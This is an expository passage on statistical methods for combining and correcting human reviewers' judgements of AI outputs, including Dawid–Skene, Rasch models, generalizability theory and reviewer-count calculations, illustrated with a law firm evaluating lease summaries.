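Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often doctors make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. One of their examples was five anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. Their model assumes that every item has a true verdict, which is hidden, and gives each reviewer a table of error rates. For C5 the tables might contain these figures:

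| | Reports a term when there is an invention | Reports a term when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40% | 2% |
| Reviewer B | 40% | 2% |
| Reviewer C | 90% | 5% |

Suppose again that one summary in five contains an invention. On the example summary, A and B reported nothing and C reported a term. The probability of an invention together with these verdicts is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0648

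and the probability of no invention together with the same verdicts is

0.8 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0384

so the chance that the term is invented is 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0384), or about 63%. The majority verdict is "not met", but it is probably wrong. The same calculation covers every other combination:

| Who reports an invented term | Summaries in 1,000 | Majority verdict on C5 | Chance of an invention |
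|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 737 | not met | 1% |
| A alone or B alone | 39 | not met | 24% |
| C alone | 103 | not met | 63% |
| A and B | 4 | met | 91% |
| C and one other | 88 | met | 98% |
| All three | 29 | met | almost 100% |

When only A reports an invention, the report is right just 24% of the time, even though A raises fewer false alarms than C. C misses one invention in ten, so when C finds nothing, that is strong evidence that there is nothing to find. The same result from A would be weak evidence.

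Giving each solicitor a fixed number of votes could not reproduce this, because how much a solicitor's verdict should count depends on which verdict they give. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) make the same objection to weighted voting in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. They add that a heavily biased reviewer can provide as much information as a more accurate one, but a reviewer who marks 90% of items "met" regardless of their content provides none.

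If the firm failed every summary with more than a 50% chance of an invention, it would catch 92% of inventions, compared with 59% by majority vote, but it would wrongly fail 5% of clean summaries instead of 0.2%. Solicitor C's scores alone would give almost the same results, so the model is mainly useful for showing the firm which solicitor to rely on for C5.

In practice the firm doesn't know the error rates at the start. It can estimate them with these steps:

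1. Give each summary a provisional verdict, usually the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional verdicts as correct, and work out each solicitor's error rates and the share of summaries with an invention.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the chance of an invention in each summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle, counting a summary with a 63% chance as 0.63 of a faulty summary and 0.37 of a clean one.

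This is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". With verdicts in exactly the proportions shown above, the estimated chance that C's lone reports are right rises from 14% after one round to 20% after two and 25% after three, before settling at 63%.

The estimate rises because of how the reports overlap. C reports a term in 22% of all summaries, but in 76% of those where A reports one. If C were reporting terms at random, the two figures would be about the same. B reports a term in only 34% of the summaries where A does, so B appears to miss many real inventions.

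The method needs at least three reviewers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show this by counting. For yes-or-no verdicts there are two error rates per reviewer, plus the share of items that are truly positive:

| Reviewers | Figures to estimate | Independent proportions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

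With two solicitors per summary, many sets of error rates would fit the verdicts equally well, so the firm would have to assume some of the rates. Three solicitors are just enough to estimate them all, and a fourth gives six more proportions than the estimates need, which the firm can use to test whether the model fits. The firm also needs many summaries, because thirty would contain only about six inventions, far too few to establish that C catches 90% of them.

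In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated that they missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. When the researchers instead treated the majority verdict as correct, the figures fell to 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. Under that method, a case that two radiologists missed is counted as free of thickening, so their errors are not counted and the third radiologist's correct finding counts as a false alarm.

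### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true verdict is fixed. Suppose A and B still catch 40% of inventions each, but both now catch all the obvious ones and miss all the subtle ones. C still catches 90% of each kind, and everyone's false alarms are as before. When C alone reports a term, it is now truly invented 74% of the time, but the model's estimate would be close to 0%.

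This happens because A and B nearly always agree, and the simplest explanation the model allows is that both are almost perfect. Every subtle invention that C reports then counts as a false alarm, so C's estimated false-alarm rate would be about 16% instead of 5%. Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, which makes the estimated error rates too low, and that a colleague who doesn't share their errors may look less skilled. They point out that the second radiologist in their example might therefore not have been the worst. Solicitors who learned C5 from the same practice summaries, or who are reassured by the same fluent wording, could mislead the firm in the same way.

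Another ambiguity is that an explanation with every hidden verdict reversed, so that "met" and "not met" change places, can fit the data equally well, as Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) note for related models in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. Researchers usually avoid this by starting from the majority verdicts, which amounts to assuming that most of the panel is usually right. A model that starts this way cannot identify a correct minority if the verdicts contain no sign that the minority is more accurate.

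The best safeguard is to include some outputs with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of AI systems on video and sound, fixed the true answers for a trusted set of items throughout the estimation and set each reviewer's starting error rates from that person's mistakes on those items. A law firm could do this with planted inventions. If some are subtle, the firm will see C catch terms that A and B both miss, and C's other lone reports will count for more. Planting only obvious inventions would make A and B seem better than they are.

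A fourth reviewer makes it possible to test the model's fit, but Walter and Irwig say that such a test may have little power to detect correlated errors. A poor fit can have causes other than correlated errors, such as reviewers becoming more alert over time.

### Comparisons with majority voting

The model does best in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared voting methods on simulated reviewers, some of whom were deliberately unhelpful. The Dawid–Skene model recovered the true verdict six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. Without the unhelpful reviewers, the advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points. When reviewers missed faults more often than they raised false alarms, as A and B do on C5, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. A vote that gave each reviewer a single weight hardly improved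 on the majority vote.

Simulated reviewers have only the errors that researchers program into them. Kohli's panel of AI models had strongly correlated errors, and on its tests the advantage almost disappeared:

| Test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, set 1 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, set 2 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
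| Choosing the better AI response | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column shows that a much better reviewer was available on three of the tests and that the Dawid–Skene model did not take full advantage of this. The firm could not pick the best reviewer this way in practice, because doing so requires knowing the correct answers.

Theory gives some idea of when the model will do better than a majority vote and when it will do worse. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a panel with a few experts and many people who guess. The model can identify the experts, but in a majority vote the guessers outvote them. In another example, some reviewers are expert in only one type of item. The model gives them too much weight on the other type, so the majority vote does better. A solicitor who is excellent on shop leases and careless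 on office leases could cause this problem if the firm pooled the two types of lease.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used a plain majority vote for its panel of AI models, citing earlier studies in which majority voting beat more complex models with 10 to 20 fairly good reviewers. With that many good reviewers, individual errors mostly cancel out, and a model that estimates each reviewer's error rate has more rates to get wrong. A panel of three solicitors is less protected from a weak member, but it also provides less data for estimating who is weak.

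Among later models, MACE estimates the probability that each reviewer is trying to answer properly, and how that person answers when not trying. GLAD adds the difficulty of each item, so a mistake on an easy summary counts against a solicitor more than a mistake on a hard one. This addresses a weakness of the Dawid–Skene model, which treats all outputs with the same true verdict as equally hard. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) found that the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many closely divided votes, and that several models that include difficulty matched the actual votes better.

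However, a better fit to the votes doesn't guarantee better verdicts. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), earlier comparisons found that GLAD did not consistently beat the Dawid–Skene model on simple tasks. Wullschleger and colleagues tested models that account for reviewer ability and item difficulty on six datasets of crowd workers' verdicts where the correct answers were known. The models' accuracy varied less across datasets than that of most alternatives, but they were not always the best choice.

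The models also give a probability for each verdict. For each sentence, Passonneau and Carpenter asked up to 25 crowd workers which dictionary sense of a word it used. For 42 of 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of its verdicts a probability above 99%, even though trained reviewers had often agreed poorly on the same words. There was no independent set of correct answers to check these probabilities against, and errors shared by the workers would make them too high. But a customer can still use such probabilities to decide which verdicts to check.

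That may be the most practical use for the law firm. The majority and the model disagree only when C alone reports a term, which would happen about three times in thirty summaries. The firm can check those leases for the term.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The lease can settle C5, but not whether a summary is "fit to send to a client unedited" (C4). Here a solicitor may simply have a higher standard than colleagues. The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates this severity and adjusts scores for it. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the original model in 1960 for people taking tests, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits the version that includes reviewers to Linacre (1989). For a met-or-not-met criterion that rewards good work, the equation is

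log(chance of "met" / chance of "not met") = quality − difficulty − severity

Each output has a quality, each criterion a difficulty and each reviewer a severity, all measured on the same scale in units called *logits*. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of "met" depends on the difference between two numbers, here the output's quality and the sum of difficulty and severity. If quality is one logit higher than that sum, the chance is 73%. For criteria with several levels, the equation also subtracts a threshold for each step up, such as from half marks to full marks. A criterion that describes a fault, such as C5, has to be reversed first so that "met" always means better work.

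Suppose a rubric has twenty equally difficult criteria, all with difficulty 0. A severe solicitor, with a severity of 1 logit, reads Summary 8, and a solicitor of average severity reads Summary 9:

| | Criteria met | Log-odds of "met" | Reviewer's severity | Corrected log-odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 8 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Summary 9 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |

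The correction reverses the ranking of the summaries. It adds 20 percentage points to a score of 60% but would add only 3 to a score of 95%, so no corrected score can exceed 100%.

The reviewers still need to share some summaries, but A and C don't have to share any with each other if both share some with B, because the model can compare them through B. But if A and B read only office leases and two other solicitors read only shop leases, nobody can tell whether the second pair is severe or the shop summaries are worse.

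The six shared summaries in the firm's cheaper assignments would give only a very rough estimate. The lease rubric has five criteria, so each solicitor would give thirty verdicts on these summaries. An estimated severity of 1 logit would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.1, so the firm couldn't be sure that the solicitor was severe at all. If the solicitors shared all thirty summaries, the margin would be about ±0.5. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also warns that severity can drift, so the firm should spread the shared summaries over the whole marking period.

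### Corrected ratings of AI outputs

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to news-summary ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained reviewers had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on a 1-to-7 scale for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Reviewers who scored the same summary agreed only modestly, with weighted kappas from 0.31 to 0.50. Some reviewers were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. Reviewer 10 was severe and also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

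T5 had the highest average score of the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. A customer choosing by the raw averages would have picked a different model than one choosing by the corrected scores. Reviewer 10 was among those who had scored one of the top two models.

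The corrected ranking may not be the right one. Severity doesn't explain the whole change, because one of the two models had already overtaken its nearest rival under a simpler statistical model with no term for reviewers. The researchers couldn't estimate a Rasch model that included all the sources, so they fitted one to each source separately. Zero severity may therefore mean something slightly different for each source. Many summaries had only one reviewer, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

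Rasch models can also reveal faults in the rubric. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) measured how hateful 5,990 social media comments were by having nine AI models answer ten questions about each one. The resulting scale put the comments in nearly the same order as a scale based on ratings from 11,143 people, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. Moving up to a stronger answer sometimes required a less hateful comment than the previous step did, so the answers didn't work as five steps on a scale.

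Agreement alone would not have revealed this problem, because Krippendorff's alpha between the AI models on the violence question was 0.758, which many researchers would accept. The problem also occurred with human reviewers, and the researchers who built the human scale had already reduced the genocide question from five answers to two because of it. If the law firm gave C2 three levels, it could run the same check and merge two of them if the solicitors' thresholds were out of order. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries, also checks that reviewers use every level and that differences in estimated quality are large compared with the error in those estimates.

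The choice between the two kinds of model depends on the criterion. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining AI models' ratings, points out that the Dawid–Skene model sorts outputs into separate classes and is therefore wrong for quality that varies continuously. That makes it a poor choice for an overall mark out of 10. The Rasch model would be an equally poor choice for C5 because it has only one figure for each reviewer. Reviewer C reports more invented terms than A and B do, and the model would treat this as severity and raise the scores of summaries that C had rightly marked down.

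## Where disagreement comes from and how many reviewers are needed

The Rasch model describes each solicitor with a single figure, severity, but solicitors also disagree for reasons other than harshness. One may know more about repair clauses, and another may be tired. Each cause has a different remedy, so the firm needs to know how much each contributes. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates this by dividing the variance of the scores (a measure of their spread) among outputs, criteria, reviewers and the interactions between them.

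### Dividing up the variance

Suppose the three solicitors score three more summaries out of 14:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 21 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Summary 22 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Summary 23 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| **Average** | **9** | **9** | **6** | **8** |

C's average is 2 points below the overall average. If the solicitors differed only in severity, C would have given Summary 21 a score of 10 − 2 = 8, but C gave it 7. The remaining −1 is particular to C and that summary. Of the nine remainders in the table, three are +1, three are −1 and three are 0. An analyst can now estimate three variances:

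- **Remainder:** the squared remainders add up to 6, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 1.5.
- **Outputs:** the summaries' averages (10, 8 and 6) have a variance of 4. The remainders account for 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 of that, which leaves 3.5.
- **Reviewers:** the solicitors' averages (9, 9 and 6) have a variance of 3, which leaves 2.5 after the same subtraction.

Real differences between the summaries therefore make up 47% of the variance, severity 33% and the remainder 20%. One solicitor's reliability is 3.5 / (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.70 for ranking the summaries, which severity doesn't affect, and 3.5 / 7.5 = 0.47 for applying a pass mark, since severity can change which summaries pass. Nine scores are far too few for trustworthy estimates, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

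*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives real figures for trained reviewers who rated the appropriateness of second-language responses. The variances were 0.871 for responses, 0.145 for reviewer severity and 0.391 for the remainder. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.69 for ranking and, by the same calculation as above, 0.62 against a fixed standard.

With separate verdicts on each criterion, the variance has seven parts:

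| Part | What it means for the lease summaries |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Some summaries are better than others on everything |
| Criteria | C1 is easier to meet than C3 |
| Reviewers | Reviewer C marks lower than the others |
| Outputs × criteria | One summary is good on rent and poor on repairs, and another is the reverse |
| Outputs × reviewers | B likes Summary 23 more than the others do, on every criterion |
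| Criteria × reviewers | C is strict about C5 and relaxed about C4 |
| Remainder | A overlooks the notice period in one summary |

The interaction between outputs and criteria shows the firm what each summary gets wrong, so it does not count as error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the same seven-part division for essays, with students in place of outputs and writing tasks in place of criteria. It treats its reviewers as *random*, meaning a sample from a larger pool of people who might have done the job. If A, B and C will judge every summary the firm ever tests, the firm can treat them as *fixed*, and their particular tastes become part of the standard. Reliability then looks higher, but the result applies only to those three reviewers. When *How many prompts, models, and runs?* switched from random to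 fixed reviewers for a panel of three AI models, reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in professional judgement into types that closely match these parts.

*Level noise* is the difference in reviewers' average marks. If reviewer A passes 70% of the summaries on C4 (fit to send to a client unedited) and reviewer C passes 40% of them, the 30-point gap is level noise.

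*Pattern noise* is a reviewer's own reaction to particular outputs or criteria. Suppose B once represented a tenant who was ruined by a repair bill. B now fails any summary that doesn't mention repairs until the last line, but is lenient about wording. B's average score is the same as A's, even though they disagree about many summaries.

*Occasion noise* is the difference between a reviewer's verdicts on the same output at different times. Reviewer A might pass a summary on Tuesday morning and fail it on Friday afternoon, just after reading a much better one.

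The firm can correct level noise with a Rasch model, or divide the work so that each assistant gets the same mixture of harsh and lenient solicitors. A clearer criterion may reduce pattern noise. If A marks every summary twice, the average of the two marks contains less occasion noise but just as much of A's severity and personal taste. Adding another solicitor reduces all three kinds of noise.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

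Borgohain and Mariathas measured these sources of disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI systems on realistic health conversations. In the data they analysed, 186 physicians judged AI responses against 34 criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, where each case was one response judged on one criterion. Of the verdicts, 77.0% were "met", and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

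The kappa for these verdicts, which measures agreement beyond chance, follows roughly from those two percentages:

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the verdicts, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
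| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians, or level noise, account for very little of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A law firm with similar reviewers would barely reduce disagreement by removing its harshest solicitor.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise by equating the 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise together. Their model has no term for the case, so the leftover 81.8% also includes real differences between responses. For example, if one response tells a patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians may notice and agree.

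The split rate can be used to roughly separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts from two people, the variance due to disagreement is half the split rate, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for level noise leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise. Differences between responses that the physicians agreed on account for about 22%. Pattern and occasion noise are still about 25 times as large as level noise, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds. However, these figures imply that kappa on a single criterion is only about 0.26. The overall kappa of 0.36 is higher partly because physicians agree that some criteria are easier to meet than others.

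Level noise isn't always small. Practitioners rated the quality of the tasks and criteria in *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on language teaching, and differences in their severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance. A severe rater has more room to mark everything down on a numerical scale than when choosing between "met" and "not met".

### Which cases split the physicians

The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about a response, and had more influence on whether the response passed. Physicians split slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Even a statistical model given a numerical representation of each case's full text predicted splits no better than guessing. The law firm probably can't tell in advance which summaries will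 divide its panel.

Disagreement varied with the quality of the response. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the pass rate was below half, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted curve peaks for middling responses and falls towards both ends. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because the researchers measured quality with the same verdicts, and a response that everyone passes can't have any splits. When they measured quality without the verdicts on the case in question, it still predicted disagreement but explained only 3.0% of it.

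*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern among four people grading physics exams with a rubric. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.92 on seven scripts that were clearly good or bad, and 0.28 on three middling ones. The lower figure comes from only three scripts, and their similar quality would reduce the ICC even if the graders disagreed no more than they did on the other seven.

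The link between missing context and split verdicts comes from labels that other physicians had already given to some of the HealthBench questions:

| Kind of question | Cases | Split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

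Physicians may disagree more when a question lacks details than when medicine has no settled answer. If the question leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, each physician may imagine a different patient. But physicians can agree that a response to an unsettled question should admit the uncertainty, and then check whether it does.

This comparison doesn't prove that supplying the missing context would remove the extra splits, because questions with missing context may also be scored on criteria that are harder to judge. Physicians split in 30.0% of cases when judging whether a response sought more context, and in 19.2% when judging whether it expressed suitable uncertainty.

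The data have two other limits. First, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician reviewers, so most disagreements are one against one, and it is impossible to tell whether one physician was careless or half the profession would have agreed with them. Second, no physician judged the same case twice, so pattern noise can't be separated from occasion noise.

### When the same person judges twice

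The firm could separate occasion noise from level and pattern noise by giving each solicitor some of the same summaries again a few weeks later. Suppose two solicitors disagree on 25% of summaries, and a solicitor's second verdict differs from the first on 10%. Occasion noise then accounts for 10 / 25 = 40% of the disagreement, and level and pattern noise for the other 60%. If a solicitor's two verdicts also differed on 25%, the solicitors would have no stable differences, and discussing their standards would not help.

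Occasion noise can be large, even among pathologists. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast tissue twice, six months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of early cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of samples with abnormal cells that were not cancer. Based on the 53% figure, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their leftover variance. This is a guess based on a different task, and the figure comes from the kind of sample that is hardest to classify.

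Student graders and their instructor were more consistent in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), where they scored the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted kappa between the instructor's two sets of scores was 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.88. The interval for the least consistent of the four student graders was 0.46 to 0.68. A customer may therefore need to measure occasion noise separately for each reviewer.

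People repeat their own ratings more consistently when the gap between ratings is shorter, perhaps because they remember what they chose. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and saw three of the pairs again later in the same round with the order reversed. They repeated their overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than one point. Ratings from different people were more than one point apart in 22% of comparisons, so much of that disagreement seems to reflect stable differences between people.

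Reviewers are least consistent when they only slightly prefer one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". Dropping the close pairs makes the remaining data more reliable, but a customer comparing two good assistants may have mostly close pairs.

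### How many reviewers each output needs

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the noise but leaves the real differences between outputs intact. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of k reviewers = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the reliability of one reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians who rated AI work on medical tasks. (They contrast it with their own 2.4%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.43 is the share of variance that comes from the work being judged, and the 2.4% is the share that comes from physicians' severity.) If 0.43 is the reliability of a single clinician, 57% of the variance in one clinician's scores is noise. With three clinicians the noise shrinks to 57 / 3 = 19, and reliability is 43 / (43 + 19) = 0.69:

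| Reviewers | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

The second and third reviewers together add 0.26 to reliability, while the last ten in the table add 0.06. Published figures fit the formula well. In the survey by Nagl, where reliability was 0.58 for one law professor, the formula gives 0.96 for all 17. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated a chatbot's answers to questions about diabetes. Reliability was 0.154 for one clinician and 0.354 for the average of three, which is still low.

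A customer can also turn the formula round to find how many reviewers a target requires:

k = target × (1 − ρ) / (ρ × (1 − target))

For a target reliability of 0.80 and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.43, k is 5.3, so the customer needs six reviewers. The diabetes study would have needed 17 clinicians per answer to reach 0.75.

The customer usually has to estimate ρ from a small trial, and the estimate may be too high. To allow for this, *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on creative drawing, first had people rate 30 drawings and then planned for the low end of the likely range. The published figures imply that one person's reliability for creativity was about 0.32 but could have been as low as 0.21. At 0.32, seven ratings per drawing would have reached the target reliability of 0.75. The researchers chose twelve, which was enough even at 0.21.

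The formula assumes that reviewers are equally reliable and make independent errors. It applies only to average scores, so the firm can't use it to predict the accuracy of a majority vote on C5 (states a term that is not in the lease).

### More reviewers or more outputs

A firm that can afford 90 readings could have three solicitors read each of 30 summaries or one solicitor read each of 90. The better choice depends on what the firm wants to know. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), no method for deciding how many outputs people should review is widely used.

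Suppose the real quality of the summaries has a variance of 9 and each reading adds noise with a variance of 12, so one solicitor's reliability is 9 / 21 = 0.43. With N summaries and K solicitors for each, the 95% margin for the assistant's average score is

1.96 × √(9/N + 12/(N × K))

The second term depends only on the total number of readings. The first shrinks only when the firm tests more summaries:

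| Summaries | Solicitors per summary | Margin for the assistant's average, in points | Reliability of one summary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | ±0.9 | 0.43 |
| 45 | 2 | ±1.1 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 3 | ±1.3 | 0.69 |
| 18 | 5 | ±1.6 | 0.79 |

Having one solicitor review each summary is best if the firm is deciding whether to buy the assistant. If it is deciding whether to send a particular summary to a client, it needs more than one solicitor to review that summary.

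But adding an output may take more time than adding a reading. If the firm has to write new criteria for every lease, and writing them takes as long as six readings, the best number of solicitors per summary is √(6 × 12 / 9) = 2.8, or about three.

These margins also assume that solicitors' consistent habits cancel out, which can't happen if one solicitor reads all 90 summaries. Severity matters less when the firm compares two assistants, because it lowers both scores. But a solicitor who prefers one assistant's bullet points would still favour it on every lease.

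Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that this kind of preference limits reliability when a single reviewer judges everything:

highest possible reliability = system variance / (system variance + system × reviewer variance)

The number of outputs does not appear in the formula. Anand's measurements come from autograders, but the same algebra applies to people. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions with one autograder but only 30 with two. One autograder could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. The firm should therefore share the 90 summaries among several solicitors, even if only one solicitor reads each summary.

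A study of professional translators supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translation, with three translators judging every output. The translators marked errors as major or minor, much as a reviewer deducts points under a rubric. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and measured how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in a repeat study.

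For the same number of ratings, having one translator rate each output gave more stable rankings than having two translators rate each output on half as many documents. Rankings were also more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document and when translators had equal shares of the work. The firm could likewise give both assistants' summaries of a lease to the same solicitor.

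Other recent work seems to recommend the opposite. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that three to five people per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice draws on simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*. The researchers imitated real sets of human labels and created two imaginary AI systems, one that answered as people do and one with added random errors. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings that could show which system was better:

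| What people labelled | To compare majority labels | To compare the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 person per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 people per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 person per item | 500 ratings, 80 people per item |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 ratings, 2 people per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 people per item |

The advice to use more than ten people therefore applies to customers who care how opinions are split. One or two people per item were usually best for comparing majority labels, although a dataset with twelve possible labels needed 100. The researchers had not checked the simulations against newly collected data. The simulated systems labelled the same items as the people, and nobody judged their work against a rubric, so the results are more relevant to a firm testing an autograder against its solicitors than to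 one testing lease summaries.

An earlier study by Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, similarly found that for ratings on a scale, even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures.

Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for the way reviewers carry their habits from one item to the next. On the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. For a measure based on the spread of opinion, the best number of people per comment rose from 9 to 20. A firm that ignores who gave each verdict could wrongly conclude that it has enough data.

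### When more reviewers do not help

Extra reviewers add little when the verdict is obvious. The firm could start with one or two solicitors per summary and add others only when the quality is middling, the range where the HealthBench physicians disagreed most.

They also can't repair an incomplete lease or a vague criterion such as "fit to send", which solicitors understand in different ways.

A larger panel also can't find differences that hardly exist. The clinicians in the diabetes study also rated answers written by other clinicians, and a single clinician's reliability was only 0.045. Reaching 0.75 would take 64 clinicians per answer. If the answers were all about equally good, even a perfect ranking would be of little use, and the customer would do better to ask whether the answers are good enough.

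The most serious error is one that all the reviewers share, such as giving too many points for fluent prose. The Spearman–Brown formula would still give a higher reliability for a larger panel, because the shared error would not make the reviewers' scores disagree.

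## Systematic errors of human reviewers

A larger panel reduces the errors that differ between solicitors but not those they share, such as giving too many points for fluent prose. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the shared error is 1.5 points. With k reviewers, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average score is √(1.5² + 2²/k):

| Reviewers | Typical error, in points |
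|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

Most of the errors below can be individual or shared. Reviewers usually differ in severity, for example, but three solicitors who trained under the same strict partner may all be severe.

### Severity and halo

Trained reviewers can differ very little in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that two trained people who marked the same school essays differed by about 1% of the score range, while the most severe and most lenient of 11 AI graders differed by 15% to 33%. This gap usually grows with the number of graders, but after an adjustment for that, the AI graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human graders'.

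Apart from the Rasch model, the simplest correction is to have each reviewer score some outputs that already have trusted scores, then subtract the reviewer's average deviation from all of that reviewer's scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the AI graders and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the removable error. In the worst case, the share of wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10%. The correction did not remove a grader's disagreements about particular essays. Having the same AI grader mark each essay several times didn't help much either, because its scores became more stable but not more accurate.

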